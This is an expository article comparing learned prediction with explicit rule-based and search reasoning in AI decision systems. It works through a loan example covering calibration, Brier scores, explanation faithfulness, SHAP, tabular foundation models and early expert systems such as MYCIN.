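# Explicit reasoning and learned prediction in AI decision systems

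## Two ways a machine can reach a decision

An AI decision system takes in a description of a case and returns a choice, such as whether to approve a loan, whether to flag a message, or which chess move to make. Computer scientists build such systems in two broad ways. They can fit a system to past cases with known outcomes, so that it predicts the outcome of a new one. Or they can have it work through explicit steps by applying rules, searching ahead through possible actions, or writing out reasoning in words. Many systems now do some of both. The design affects how often a system is right, how far people can rely on the probabilities it gives, and what record it leaves for someone who later asks why it made a decision.

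A *learned predictor* is a system that learns to map cases to outcomes from past examples. During training, an algorithm adjusts the system's numerical parameters until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. Nobody writes the mapping by hand. A large neural network has billions of parameters, and a person cannot tell why one case scored higher than another just by reading them.

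An *explicit representation* is a set of facts, rules, states or sentences that a person can read and that the system operates on. The rule "Decline if the debt ratio is above 0.4" is an explicit representation if the program looks it up and applies it, but not if it appears only in a staff manual.

A *reasoning trace* is the record of the intermediate steps between a case and a decision. It comes in three forms:

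- A *rule derivation* lists which rules applied to which facts and what each one added, down to the conclusion.
- A *search tree* holds the actions the system considered, the states those actions would lead to, and the value the system gave each state.
- *Generated text* is what a language model (a network that learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next) writes before its answer. Researchers call this a chain of thought.

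The decision depends on these traces to different degrees. If a step is removed from a rule derivation, the conclusion no longer follows, because the program had no other way to reach it. A search program picks its move by comparing the values in the tree, although a learned predictor may have supplied those values. A language model computes its answer from the original input and the text it has written so far, so the answer can in principle depend little on the written steps.

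### A loan application

In an invented application to a bank, the applicant has an income of 30,000, a debt ratio of 0.45 (debt payments take 45% of income) and one missed payment. A bank employee has added a note to the file that the missed payment was the bank's own error.

The bank will have the income, debt ratio and count of missed payments for thousands of earlier borrowers, so a predictor can learn how each number relates to default. The note is a sentence about this one file. It leaves the count of missed payments at one but changes what that count is evidence of, so a decision that ignores the note penalizes the applicant for the bank's mistake. A predictor with three numerical inputs cannot take the note as input. A rule-based program can use it only if somebody has written a rule about corrected entries. A language model can take it in as text but may not give it any weight.

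### From a probability to a decision

A probability of default is not yet a decision. Suppose the bank makes a profit of 1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 5,000 on a default, while declining brings it neither. If p is the probability of default, approving is worth on average

(1 − p) × 1,000 − p × 5,000 = 1,000 − 6,000p.

The bank's expected profit on a loan is positive only when the default probability p is below 1,000/6,000, or about 0.167. At p = 0.10, the bank gains an average of 400 per approved loan. At p = 0.30, it loses an average of 800, even though 70% of such borrowers repay.

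The general rule is to pick the option with the lowest expected cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, pointed out that it can therefore be right to act as if one thing were true when another is more probable. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Yet software often uses a preset probability threshold of 0.5. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that this setting is "most likely not optimal". In the loan example above, it would lead the bank to approve applicants with a default probability just under 0.5 and lose an average of nearly 2,000 on each.

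The five-to-one ratio of loss to profit has a precedent in real data. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) describes 1,000 people by 20 attributes and includes a table of costs: 5 for classing a bad customer as good and 1 for classing a good customer as bad. Elkan objected that these entries do not share a baseline. The table counts the profit the bank forgoes by rejecting a good customer as a cost of 1, but it does not count the profit the bank makes by accepting one. A bank with one customer of each kind (good or bad, accepted or rejected) loses 4 overall, and a bank with four repaid loans gains 4. The difference is 8, but the table gives 6. This error does not change the cut-off, since 1 × (1 − p) equals 5 × p at one sixth as before, but profit forecasts based on the table would be wrong. Elkan's remedy was to measure every gain and loss from the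 bank's position before the decision, as the sum above does.

The cut-off depends on the costs, not on the predictor. In Elkan's card-fraud example, refusing a payment gains $20 if it is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate, while approving it loses the full amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% if it is legitimate. With these figures, a $100 payment is worth approving up to a fraud probability of about 0.15, and a $1,000 payment only up to about 0.04. The same predictor can be used for both, provided that its probabilities match the actual rates of fraud.

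### Measuring how good the probabilities are

*Accuracy* is the share of cases in which the option with the highest probability is right. It is the most familiar measure but a poor guide to the bank's interests. If 80 of every 100 applicants repay, a system that predicts repayment for everybody is 80% accurate. A bank that therefore lends to all 100 earns 80,000 and loses 100,000, a net loss of 20,000.

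*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated predictor gives applicants a default probability of 0.10, about 10% of them default. Calibration errors near the cut-off cost the bank money. If a predictor gives 0.12 to a group whose actual default rate is 20%, the bank approves them all and loses an average of 200 per loan.

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. Suppose a predictor gives 600 applicants a 0.90 chance of repaying and 540 of them repay, so the gap is zero. It gives another 400 applicants a 0.70 chance and 240 repay, so the gap is 0.10. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04.

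*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) describes this number as discontinuous, meaning that a tiny change in the predictions can change it a lot. If 100 applicants are each given a default probability of 0.5 and 50 of them default, the error is zero. If the predictions were instead 0.51 for the 50 who defaulted and 0.49 for the rest, each would be slightly more accurate, but the error without bins would rise to 0.49, because everyone at 0.51 defaulted and nobody at 0.49 did. Bins reduce this effect, but the result then depends on where their borders fall.

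A perfectly calibrated model can also be useless. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives the example of a spam filter that assigns every email the overall rate of spam. Its probabilities match the frequencies, but they are the same for every email, so they can't be used to separate spam from legitimate email.

The *Brier score* penalises both faults. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of it for a benchmark of about 92,000 questions. For each option, the evaluator takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the option was right and 0 if it was not, and squares the difference. The score is the sum of these squares. It runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. With two options, a system that puts 0.8 on the right one scores (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. If it puts 0.8 on the wrong one, it scores (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28. An even split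 scores 0.5 whichever option is right. In the example of the 100 applicants, where the calibration error rose sharply, the average Brier score falls from 0.50 to 0.48, which roughly matches the small size of the improvement.

Some authors, including Roitman, square the error on one option only, which halves every two-option score and gives a range from 0 to 1. Readers therefore need to know which version each source used before comparing scores. In either version, a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the true probability. If an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.42 on the 0-to-2 scale, while overclaiming at 0.9 or hedging at 0.5 gives 0.50.

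Calibration alone is not enough to choose between models. *General Decision Models* (2026) compares several systems, including two language models that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Intern-Decision-2B had a lower expected calibration error than Jev (0.021 against 0.053), but it was right only 56% of the time, against 78% for Jev, and had a worse Brier score (0.553 against 0.287).

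### Faithfulness and plausibility

Those measures concern the answer, but the explanation that comes with it needs its own standards. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguished two that researchers had often treated as one. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the answer, and *plausibility* is how convincing the explanation seems to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was correct.

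Suppose the bank declines the applicant and the system gives the missed payment as the reason, but deleting the missed payment from the record would not change the predicted probability of default because the debt ratio alone determined it. The explanation is plausible, since a loan officer would easily believe it, but it is unfaithful. It also harms the applicant, who will spend time getting the bank's error corrected and then be declined again. Conversely, a complete list of a predictor's arithmetic would be faithful, but few applicants would find it useful.

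Jacovi and Goldberg thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. They also argued that people cannot assess faithfulness by inspecting explanations, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need one. Testing whether explanations help users make better decisions does not measure faithfulness either. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would learn to trust the more sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights contained no information about how the system worked.

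Explicit systems can have the same problem. Jacovi and Goldberg were wary of the idea that some models are inherently interpretable and treated it as a claim that needs checking. A rule derivation reports the rules that the program applied. But if it reads "default probability above 0.167, therefore decline" and a neural network produced the probability, the derivation accurately describes the last step and omits how the network arrived at that number, which is what mattered to the applicant.

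Language models learn from human writing, and developers then commonly train them further on people's ratings of their answers. Both stages favour text that reads well. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes language models' explanations of their own answers as "plausible by default", and suggests that training on human ratings may make them less faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation simpler than the computation it explains would be faithful in every case, and asked researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and inputs. That has proved hard, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about such measurement, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests, which do not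 always agree.

### The "System 1" and "System 2" labels

Writers on AI often describe the contrast between prediction and reasoning in terms from psychology. System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless, as in recognising a face, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and effortful, as in long division. Roitman traces the terms to the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, and their popularity to Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). The idea is older. In an early study, Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans gave subjects a logic puzzle and found that their explanations were often unfaithful, citing reasons that had not driven their choices.

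Some psychologists dispute the theory. Magda Osman argued that the evidence fits equally well with a single system that varies by degrees. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected that the supposed features of each system do not always occur together in experiments, so a process can be fast but deliberate.

In AI, the labels "System 1" and "System 2" are used for several different contrasts. *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) uses System 1 for solvers that react from past experience alone, and System 2 for solvers that reason about the problem at hand. Chen and colleagues note that many studies of language models use the terms for shorter and longer reasoning by the same model. Since September 2026, "System One" has also been a product label. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026)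 applied it to a language model that returns only probabilities. In *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, the programmer Willison (2026) preferred the plainer name "decision models".

The analogy fits machines only loosely, and language models strain it most. Roitman calls them "System 2 machines" because they can write out long chains of steps. The formula for how they do so, which Roitman also gives, is

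p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the input and each y is a token (a word or piece of a word). Every factor is a prediction the same network makes from the input and the tokens already written, so a 500-token chain of thought uses the learned predictor 500 times. The written steps are an explicit representation, since a person can read them and the model operates on them. The model moves from one step to the next by a learned mapping, whereas a rule-based program would apply a rule that somebody could look up. A single model can fall under both labels. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-6 Luna once as an ordinary language model and once through an OpenAI service that returns only probabilities.

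Most authors who use the analogy concede that it is only an analogy. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) calls the parallel "functional rather than mechanistic", meaning that it concerns inputs and outputs. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) defends "System 2 Thinking" as an umbrella term but grants that researchers still dispute whether extra computation while a model answers captures what psychologists mean by it.

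Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues explicitly decline to assume that the slow system is the one to trust when the two disagree, although the labels also suggest this. People need slow thinking for complicated arithmetic but handle perception better without it. A machine's fast solvers may likewise do better than its slow ones once they have enough experience of a task.

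## Learning a risk score from past cases

*Logistic regression* is the simplest way to turn records of past loans into a probability of default. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) regard such linear models as the only approach that could be called the industry standard in credit scoring.

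The sum is a *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is zero when the probability p is one half, and negative below that. Suppose the bank's past loans yield this formula:

log-odds of default = −3.0 + 4.0 × debt ratio + 0.8 × missed payments − 0.02 × income in thousands

For the applicant with a debt ratio of 0.45, one missed payment and an income of 30,000, this gives

−3.0 + 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 = −1.0.

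The probability of default is 1/(1 + e^1.0), or about 0.27. That is above the cut-off of 0.167, so the bank declines. With no missed payment, the log-odds would be −1.8 and the probability 0.14, and the bank would approve. The bank therefore declines the application because of its own mistake. The formula has no term for the note that explains the mistake. An employee who reads the note can set the count of missed payments to zero and run the formula again, but that relies on the employee's judgment of what the note means.

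The weights come from an algorithm that starts with arbitrary values and improves them step by step. At each step it computes a probability for every past borrower and penalises it by the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. If the formula gives a borrower a 0.27 chance of default, the penalty is 1.31 if that borrower defaulted and 0.31 if not. The algorithm then shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the total penalty. One borrower's influence on a weight is proportional to

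(outcome − p) × input,

where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. A borrower with one missed payment and a predicted probability of 0.27 therefore pulls the missed-payment weight up by 0.73 units after a default, and down by 0.27 after repaying. The algorithm stops when these pulls cancel out for every weight.

The constant term (−3.0 here) has an input of 1 for everyone, so fitting it makes the predicted probabilities add up to the actual number of defaults. Logistic regression therefore matches the overall default rate in the data used to fit it. Baesens and colleagues found that this largely held for new loans. Across 14 datasets, logistic regression's average prediction was only 0.08 percentage points below the actual default rate.

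### Boosted trees and tabular foundation models

The formula above adds 0.8 for a missed payment whatever the applicant's debts. If missed payments mattered mainly for heavily indebted applicants, an analyst would have to notice this and add a term for the combination. *Gradient-boosted trees* find such combinations automatically. A decision tree sorts cases into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the debt ratio is above 0.4. The boosting algorithm starts with the same probability for everyone. It then builds a small tree to predict the remaining errors, adds a fraction of the tree's output to the log-odds, and repeats these two steps hundreds of times.

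Suppose the starting probability, p, is 0.20 for every borrower. The first tree groups together 100 borrowers with a high debt ratio and at least one missed payment, of whom 35 defaulted, 15 more than predicted. A standard version of the algorithm divides this excess by the sum of p(1 − p) over the group, which is 16, to get a correction of 0.94. It then adds perhaps a tenth of that to the group's log-odds, which raises the probability from 0.20 to about 0.215. The algorithm fits later trees to the errors that remain. A person can read any one tree, but the score is the sum of all of them.

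A *tabular foundation model* makes predictions without being fitted to the bank's data. Its developers generate millions of artificial tables, each from a randomly chosen mechanism that links inputs to an outcome. They hide some of the outcomes in each table and train a neural network to predict them from the rest. The bank then gives the trained network its table of past borrowers and the new applicant's data, and the network returns a probability in a single pass, without changing its parameters. As Baesens and colleagues explain, the network approximates a Bayesian calculation that averages over the mechanisms that could have produced the bank's table, giving more weight to the more likely ones. The quality of the prediction depends on how closely the artificial mechanisms resemble real lending.

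The best-known line of these models is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs. The first version handled up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' report on the September 2026 release, gives limits of a million rows and 6,000 columns. It also reports a score of 1866 on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets that ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. Three popular boosted-tree programs scored lower: LightGBM 1404, CatBoost 1394 and XGBoost 1352. These scores were obtained with tuning and averaging of several models. On the usual Elo scale, TabPFN-3.5's 462-point lead over LightGBM means winning about 93% of head-to-head comparisons.

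Elo ratings reflect how often a method wins but not by how much, and in credit scoring the margins are small. Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets by *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. TabPFN-3, the predecessor of the current model, averaged 0.764, and CatBoost, the best of the older methods, averaged 0.750. But TabPFN-3 came first much more often, in 25 of 70 test runs compared with 4 for CatBoost. Its lead was also larger when data were scarce. With samples of 750 loans, TabPFN-3 reached 0.700, CatBoost 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673. With 30,000 loans, TabPFN-3 reached 0.763 and CatBoost 0.754.

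TabPFN-3 was better at ranking borrowers than at estimating their risk. It underestimated the overall default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, whereas CatBoost overestimated it by 1.27. If TabPFN-3 underestimated risk by the same amount at the bank's cut-off, the bank would approve applicants with a true default probability of up to 0.18 and lose about 85 on each loan at that limit. The usual remedy is to fit a simple correction that maps the model's predicted probabilities to observed default rates.

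*Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 methods on 142 datasets. The foundation models did well on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but boosted trees and conventional neural networks beat them on larger tables and on tasks where the new cases came from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. TabPFN-3.5 has since ranked first overall on this benchmark, although Prior Labs reports that tuned neural networks still lead on the benchmark's large, grouped and time-ordered datasets. Some of the researchers behind the benchmark work at Prior Labs, so the credit study, by university researchers and one bank employee, is more independent evidence.

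The newer versions also accept free-text columns, so the bank could add one for notes. But the model would need past files with similar notes and known outcomes to learn what "the bank's own error" implies. The bank would also need a commercial licence, because the free one forbids using the model's output in business decisions.

### Formulas against expert judgement

Psychologists began comparing statistical scores with expert judgement long before these methods existed. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes the *clinical* method, in which people consider the facts informally and perhaps discuss them, from the *mechanical* method, in which a formal procedure such as an equation combines the facts. "Clinical" here covers judgements by loan officers and admissions committees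 as well as doctors.

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed the early studies and found that formulas did better than clinical judgement. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes searched the literature and found no study in which clinical judgement had beaten a formula that used the same coded inputs.

Dawes's own example came from the University of Oregon, where faculty members had rated 111 psychology graduate students on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Dawes predicted these ratings from three facts in the students' applications: a test score, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college. A formula with fitted weights correlated 0.38 with the ratings when checked on students outside the fitting sample. The admissions committee's judgements correlated only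 0.19. A cruder formula, which put the three facts on a common scale and weighted them equally, did best, at 0.48.

The committee's correlation should be read with some caution. It is based on only 23 students, because the committee's rating scale had changed slightly from year to year. It also excludes rejected applicants, whom the faculty could not rate, so it would not reflect any success the committee had in turning away the weakest ones.

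Equal weights can predict better than fitted ones because fitted weights reflect chance patterns in a small sample. Dawes estimated that fitting helps only when there are at least 15 or 20 past cases per input. A bank with three inputs and thousands of past loans has far more than that.

Dawes argued that the formulas succeeded because experts are good at choosing and coding the relevant facts but bad at combining them. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the coded features did.

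Loan officers did better against formulas. Robert Libby asked 43 of them to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios that the officers had requested. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. Libby also fitted a linear formula to each officer's judgements to test whether the officer's own policy would work better if applied consistently. These formulas classified 72% of the firms correctly. Lewis Goldberg then reanalysed the data after rescaling the ratios, many of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72% of the formulas were more accurate than the officers whose judgements they modelled.

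A later meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than clinical prediction on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. In many studies the two were about equally accurate, and the argument for mechanical prediction was that it is cheaper and more consistent.

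A risk score does not require a complicated formula. *Decoding human behavior with big data?* (Katsikopoulos and Canellas, 2022) reviews comparisons in which complex algorithms predicted human behaviour no more accurately than simple rules of thumb, and sometimes less accurately, for example in elections and bail decisions. It also cites evidence that risk scores may do little good in practice. In Virginia courts, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to defendants with low scores, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

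### Where learned scores go wrong

A score can be accurate for a reason that makes it unsafe to act on. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a program that learned readable rules from the same records produced a rule that asthma *lowered* the risk of death. This was true in the records because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home without the care that had protected them.

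The researchers decided against using the neural network because it might have learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody had noticed. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who described the episode in 2015, returned to the problem with an additive model, which shows each input's effect on the score as a separate curve. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but the researchers could now see the asthma term and remove it.

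Asthma was a *proxy*, an input that predicts the outcome because it is associated with something else, in this case intensive care. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network for chest X-rays that used another proxy, the word "portable" on the images, which identifies the type of X-ray machine. Such a model may look accurate until a hospital buys new equipment.

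Such changes are examples of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases used to fit a system and the cases it is now used on. Ordinary testing can miss it. Purucker and colleagues imagine two people with the same records of card payments. Alice wants to find past frauds that nobody has caught, so she can test a model on a random sample of the records. Bob wants to stop fraud in future payments, so he has to train on earlier payments and test on later ones. If he tested on a random sample instead, he would overestimate how well the model will work. How the data is split can also change which model seems best. On two datasets made up of distinct groups, the researchers found that random splits substantially changed the ranking of methods.

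Distribution shift can make a score's probabilities inaccurate without changing its ranking. Suppose a recession doubles everyone's odds of default. The version of the applicant with no missed payment now has a default probability of 0.25, but the formula still gives 0.14. The bank approves the loan and loses about 490 on average on such loans. The score's AUC stays the same because the order of the applicants has not changed.

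Lenders also have incomplete data, because they find out whether an applicant repays only if they approve the loan. Suppose that 1,000 people with a missed payment apply, and that 30% of them would default. Loan officers approve the 200 with the most reassuring references, and only 10% of those default. If the references are not in the data, a predictor trained on these loans will estimate a 10% default rate for everyone with a missed payment. The bank would then expect to earn 400 on each such loan, but if it approved the whole group, it would lose an average of 800 per loan.

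A test on past borrowers would not reveal the mistake, because the rejected applicants are missing from the test data too. Methods of *reject inference* estimate how these people would have behaved, but the estimates depend on assumptions that the bank's own data cannot confirm. The bank could find out more directly by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. In this example, 280 of the 800 rejected applicants (35%) would default, so 100 such loans would cost the bank about 110,000.

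### Explaining a single score

In a linear formula, anyone can calculate exactly how much each input contributed. For the applicant, debt added 1.8 to the log-odds, the missed payment added 0.8 and income subtracted 0.6, so debt appears to matter most. But these figures compare the applicant with somebody who has no debt, no missed payments and no income. A typical applicant is a more natural reference point. Suppose the average applicant has a debt ratio of 0.30, 0.2 missed payments and an income of 40,000, which gives log-odds of −2.44. The applicant's log-odds are 1.44 higher, and the difference breaks down as follows:

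- debt ratio: 4.0 × (0.45 − 0.30) = 0.60
- missed payments: 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- income: −0.02 × (30 − 40) = 0.20

Now the missed payment comes first. Both calculations are correct, so even an exact explanation depends on a choice of reference point.

Boosted trees and neural networks have no such terms to read off. The most popular substitute is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP starts from reference values, usually taken from a sample of other cases, and switches the inputs one by one to the applicant's actual values. It records how much each switch changes the model's output. Because the change can depend on which inputs have already switched, it averages over every possible order:

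contribution of input i = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of inputs that switched before i, and v is the model's output at that point. The contributions always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. For the linear formula, with the average applicant as the reference, they are 0.60, 0.64 and 0.20, as above.

SHAP values are harder to interpret when inputs interact. Suppose a different model gives everyone log-odds of −2.0 and adds 1.2 only for people who have both a high debt ratio and a missed payment. The applicant has both, so the log-odds are −0.8, the probability is 0.31 and the bank declines. Whichever input is switched second gets the whole 1.2, and SHAP averages over the two orders, so each input is assigned 0.6. Removing the missed payment would lower the log-odds to −2.0, a probability of 0.12, and the bank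 would approve. But an applicant might read the 0.6 as the effect of removing it and expect log-odds of −1.4, a probability of 0.20, which the bank would still decline.

Other methods divide the credit differently. LIME generates artificial cases close to the applicant's and fits a small linear formula to the model's outputs for them, so its results depend on how close those cases are. Methods also differ in how they treat correlated inputs. Some versions of SHAP replace a missing value with one that usually accompanies the known values, and can then give credit to an input the model never uses. Experiments can't determine which division is right, because each method defines "contribution" differently.

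In a blog post about a talk by the theorist Ulrike von Luxburg, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman writes that a company that uses such a model to refuse a loan may not want to reveal the real reason, since applicants could then make minimal changes to get approved. Different methods can give very different explanations of the same prediction, so the company can pick one that is defensible by some standard but hides the real reason.

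Von Luxburg also presented a mathematical result that applies when everyone is honest. An extended version of SHAP adds terms for pairs of inputs, then for triples, and so on. Once it includes the largest combination that the model uses, it recovers the model exactly. Ordinary SHAP is enough for a model without interactions, but people could have read that model directly. The list of terms becomes too long to read when the model is complicated. The 20 attributes in the German credit data already allow 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

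### Rudin's case for interpretable models

To address these problems, Rudin proposes using models that people can understand directly for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining opaque ones. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Rudin thinks no explanation simpler than the model can be faithful in every case. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are.

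Even an explanation that matches every prediction can misdescribe how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an approximation could reproduce the scores by using race instead.

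At least for tables with meaningful columns, Rudin rejects as a myth the usual defence of opaque models, that they are more accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The CORELS algorithm found these rules by minimising the error rate plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, a rule must lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included.

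Short models also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If a form has 130 factors and staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

Rudin's evidence from lending is a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it, but interpretable models predicted default equally well. Rudin offers a general reason to expect this. A finite dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which Rudin calls the *Rashomon set*. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to understand. Finding that model can still take a lot of computing and expert time.

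Rudin also argues that a formula people can read makes it easier to account for facts outside the database, such as the note in the loan file. With the linear formula, an employee can see that the missed payment added 0.8 and subtract it. But the employee can correct an opaque model's score just as easily, by setting the number of missed payments to zero and running the model again. Rudin's argument is stronger when the outside fact corresponds to no input. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. A judge who could see the formula would know to consider the seriousness of the crime separately.

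The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence against complex machine learning than it first appears. As Rudin acknowledges, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison shows that courts could do without a secret formula, but not how the three rules would perform against the best learned predictor.

Newer predictors may also be more accurate than readable models. In the credit study, TabPFN-3 had an AUC 0.027 higher than logistic regression on samples of 750 loans. Given pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, it would rank the defaulter as riskier in about 27 more of every 1,000 pairs, which could be worth money to a large lender. But Rudin's claim was about what analysts can achieve when they study a model, improve the data and try again, while a benchmark tests every method on the same fixed table.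 In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, Rudin found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and that correcting the data brought much larger gains. Neither the benchmark nor this single project shows how much accuracy a bank would lose today by requiring a readable model.

An additive model with a few curves is easy to follow, but Hullman points out that each interaction an analyst adds makes it harder to follow. Some critics would rather test opaque models than explain them. In medicine, they propose clinical trials to find out whether patients do better when doctors use the model. Such a trial could have exposed the danger of the asthma rule without anyone reading the model, but only after putting some patients at risk.

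Equally accurate models can also lead to different decisions about the same applicant, and interpretability does not solve this problem. Suppose two short formulas predict default equally well, one from debt and missed payments and the other from debt and years in the current job. A lender using the first would decline the applicant, while a lender using the second would approve the loan. Rudin sees an advantage in having many equally accurate models, because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. But the applicant's outcome depends on that choice, and the applicant would not learn that the second formula exists from even a perfectly faithful explanation of the first.

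## Deriving a decision by rules or by search

A rule-based program decides cases by steps that somebody wrote down beforehand. In the loan example, the bank could replace its risk score with three rules:

- Rule 1: if the debt ratio is above 0.40, the applicant has high debt.
- Rule 2: if the file shows a missed payment, the applicant has recent arrears.
- Rule 3: if the applicant has high debt and recent arrears, refuse the loan.

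The part of the program that applies the rules is the *inference engine*. In *forward chaining*, it starts from the facts. It looks for a rule whose conditions all hold, adds that rule's conclusion to the facts, and repeats this until no rule adds anything new. For the applicant with a debt ratio of 0.45 and one missed payment, it produces this derivation:

1. The debt ratio is 0.45 (from the file).
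2. There is one missed payment (from the file).
3. The applicant has high debt (rule 1, from line 1).
4. The applicant has recent arrears (rule 2, from line 2).
5. Refuse the loan (rule 3, from lines 3 and 4).

In *backward chaining*, the engine starts from the question, here whether to refuse the applicant. It looks for rules that end in a refusal and finds rule 3. Rule 3 requires high debt and recent arrears, so the engine applies rule 1 to the debt ratio and then rule 2 to the payment record. The conclusion is the same, but the engine looks up only the facts it needs. If the debt ratio were 0.35, the engine would stop after rule 1 without checking the payment record. Backward chaining therefore suits consultations in which someone has to answer a question to supply each fact.

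Suppose an employee reads the note about the bank's error and withdraws line 2. Line 4 depended on line 2, and line 5 depended on line 4, so both lose their support, while line 3 is unaffected. An engine that has stored its earlier conclusions must find and delete the ones that no longer hold. It can do that only if it has a record of what each conclusion depends on, which the derivation provides.

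The program no longer concludes "refuse", but it does not conclude "approve" either, because no rule has that conclusion. The bank needs a further convention, such as approving every applicant who is not refused. That convention would approve an applicant with the same income, a debt ratio of 0.95 and no missed payments, because no rule covers extreme debt alone. The risk formula from the previous section gives this applicant a default probability of 0.55, at which the bank loses an average of about 2,300 per loan.

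### MYCIN

Researchers at Stanford University built the best-documented rule-based system, MYCIN, in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics. It was an *expert system*, a program meant to solve specialist problems with knowledge taken from specialists. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, written by MYCIN's developers, describes it as mainly backward-chaining, meaning that it started with which organisms needed treatment and worked back to facts about the patient. When no rule could supply a fact, it asked the doctor, and if the doctor did not know, it ignored the rule that needed it.

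The system grew to about 500 rules. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* prints one of them in full. Under this rule, if an organism has a negative Gram stain (a laboratory dye test), is rod-shaped, and grows without oxygen, there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that it is *Bacteroides*.

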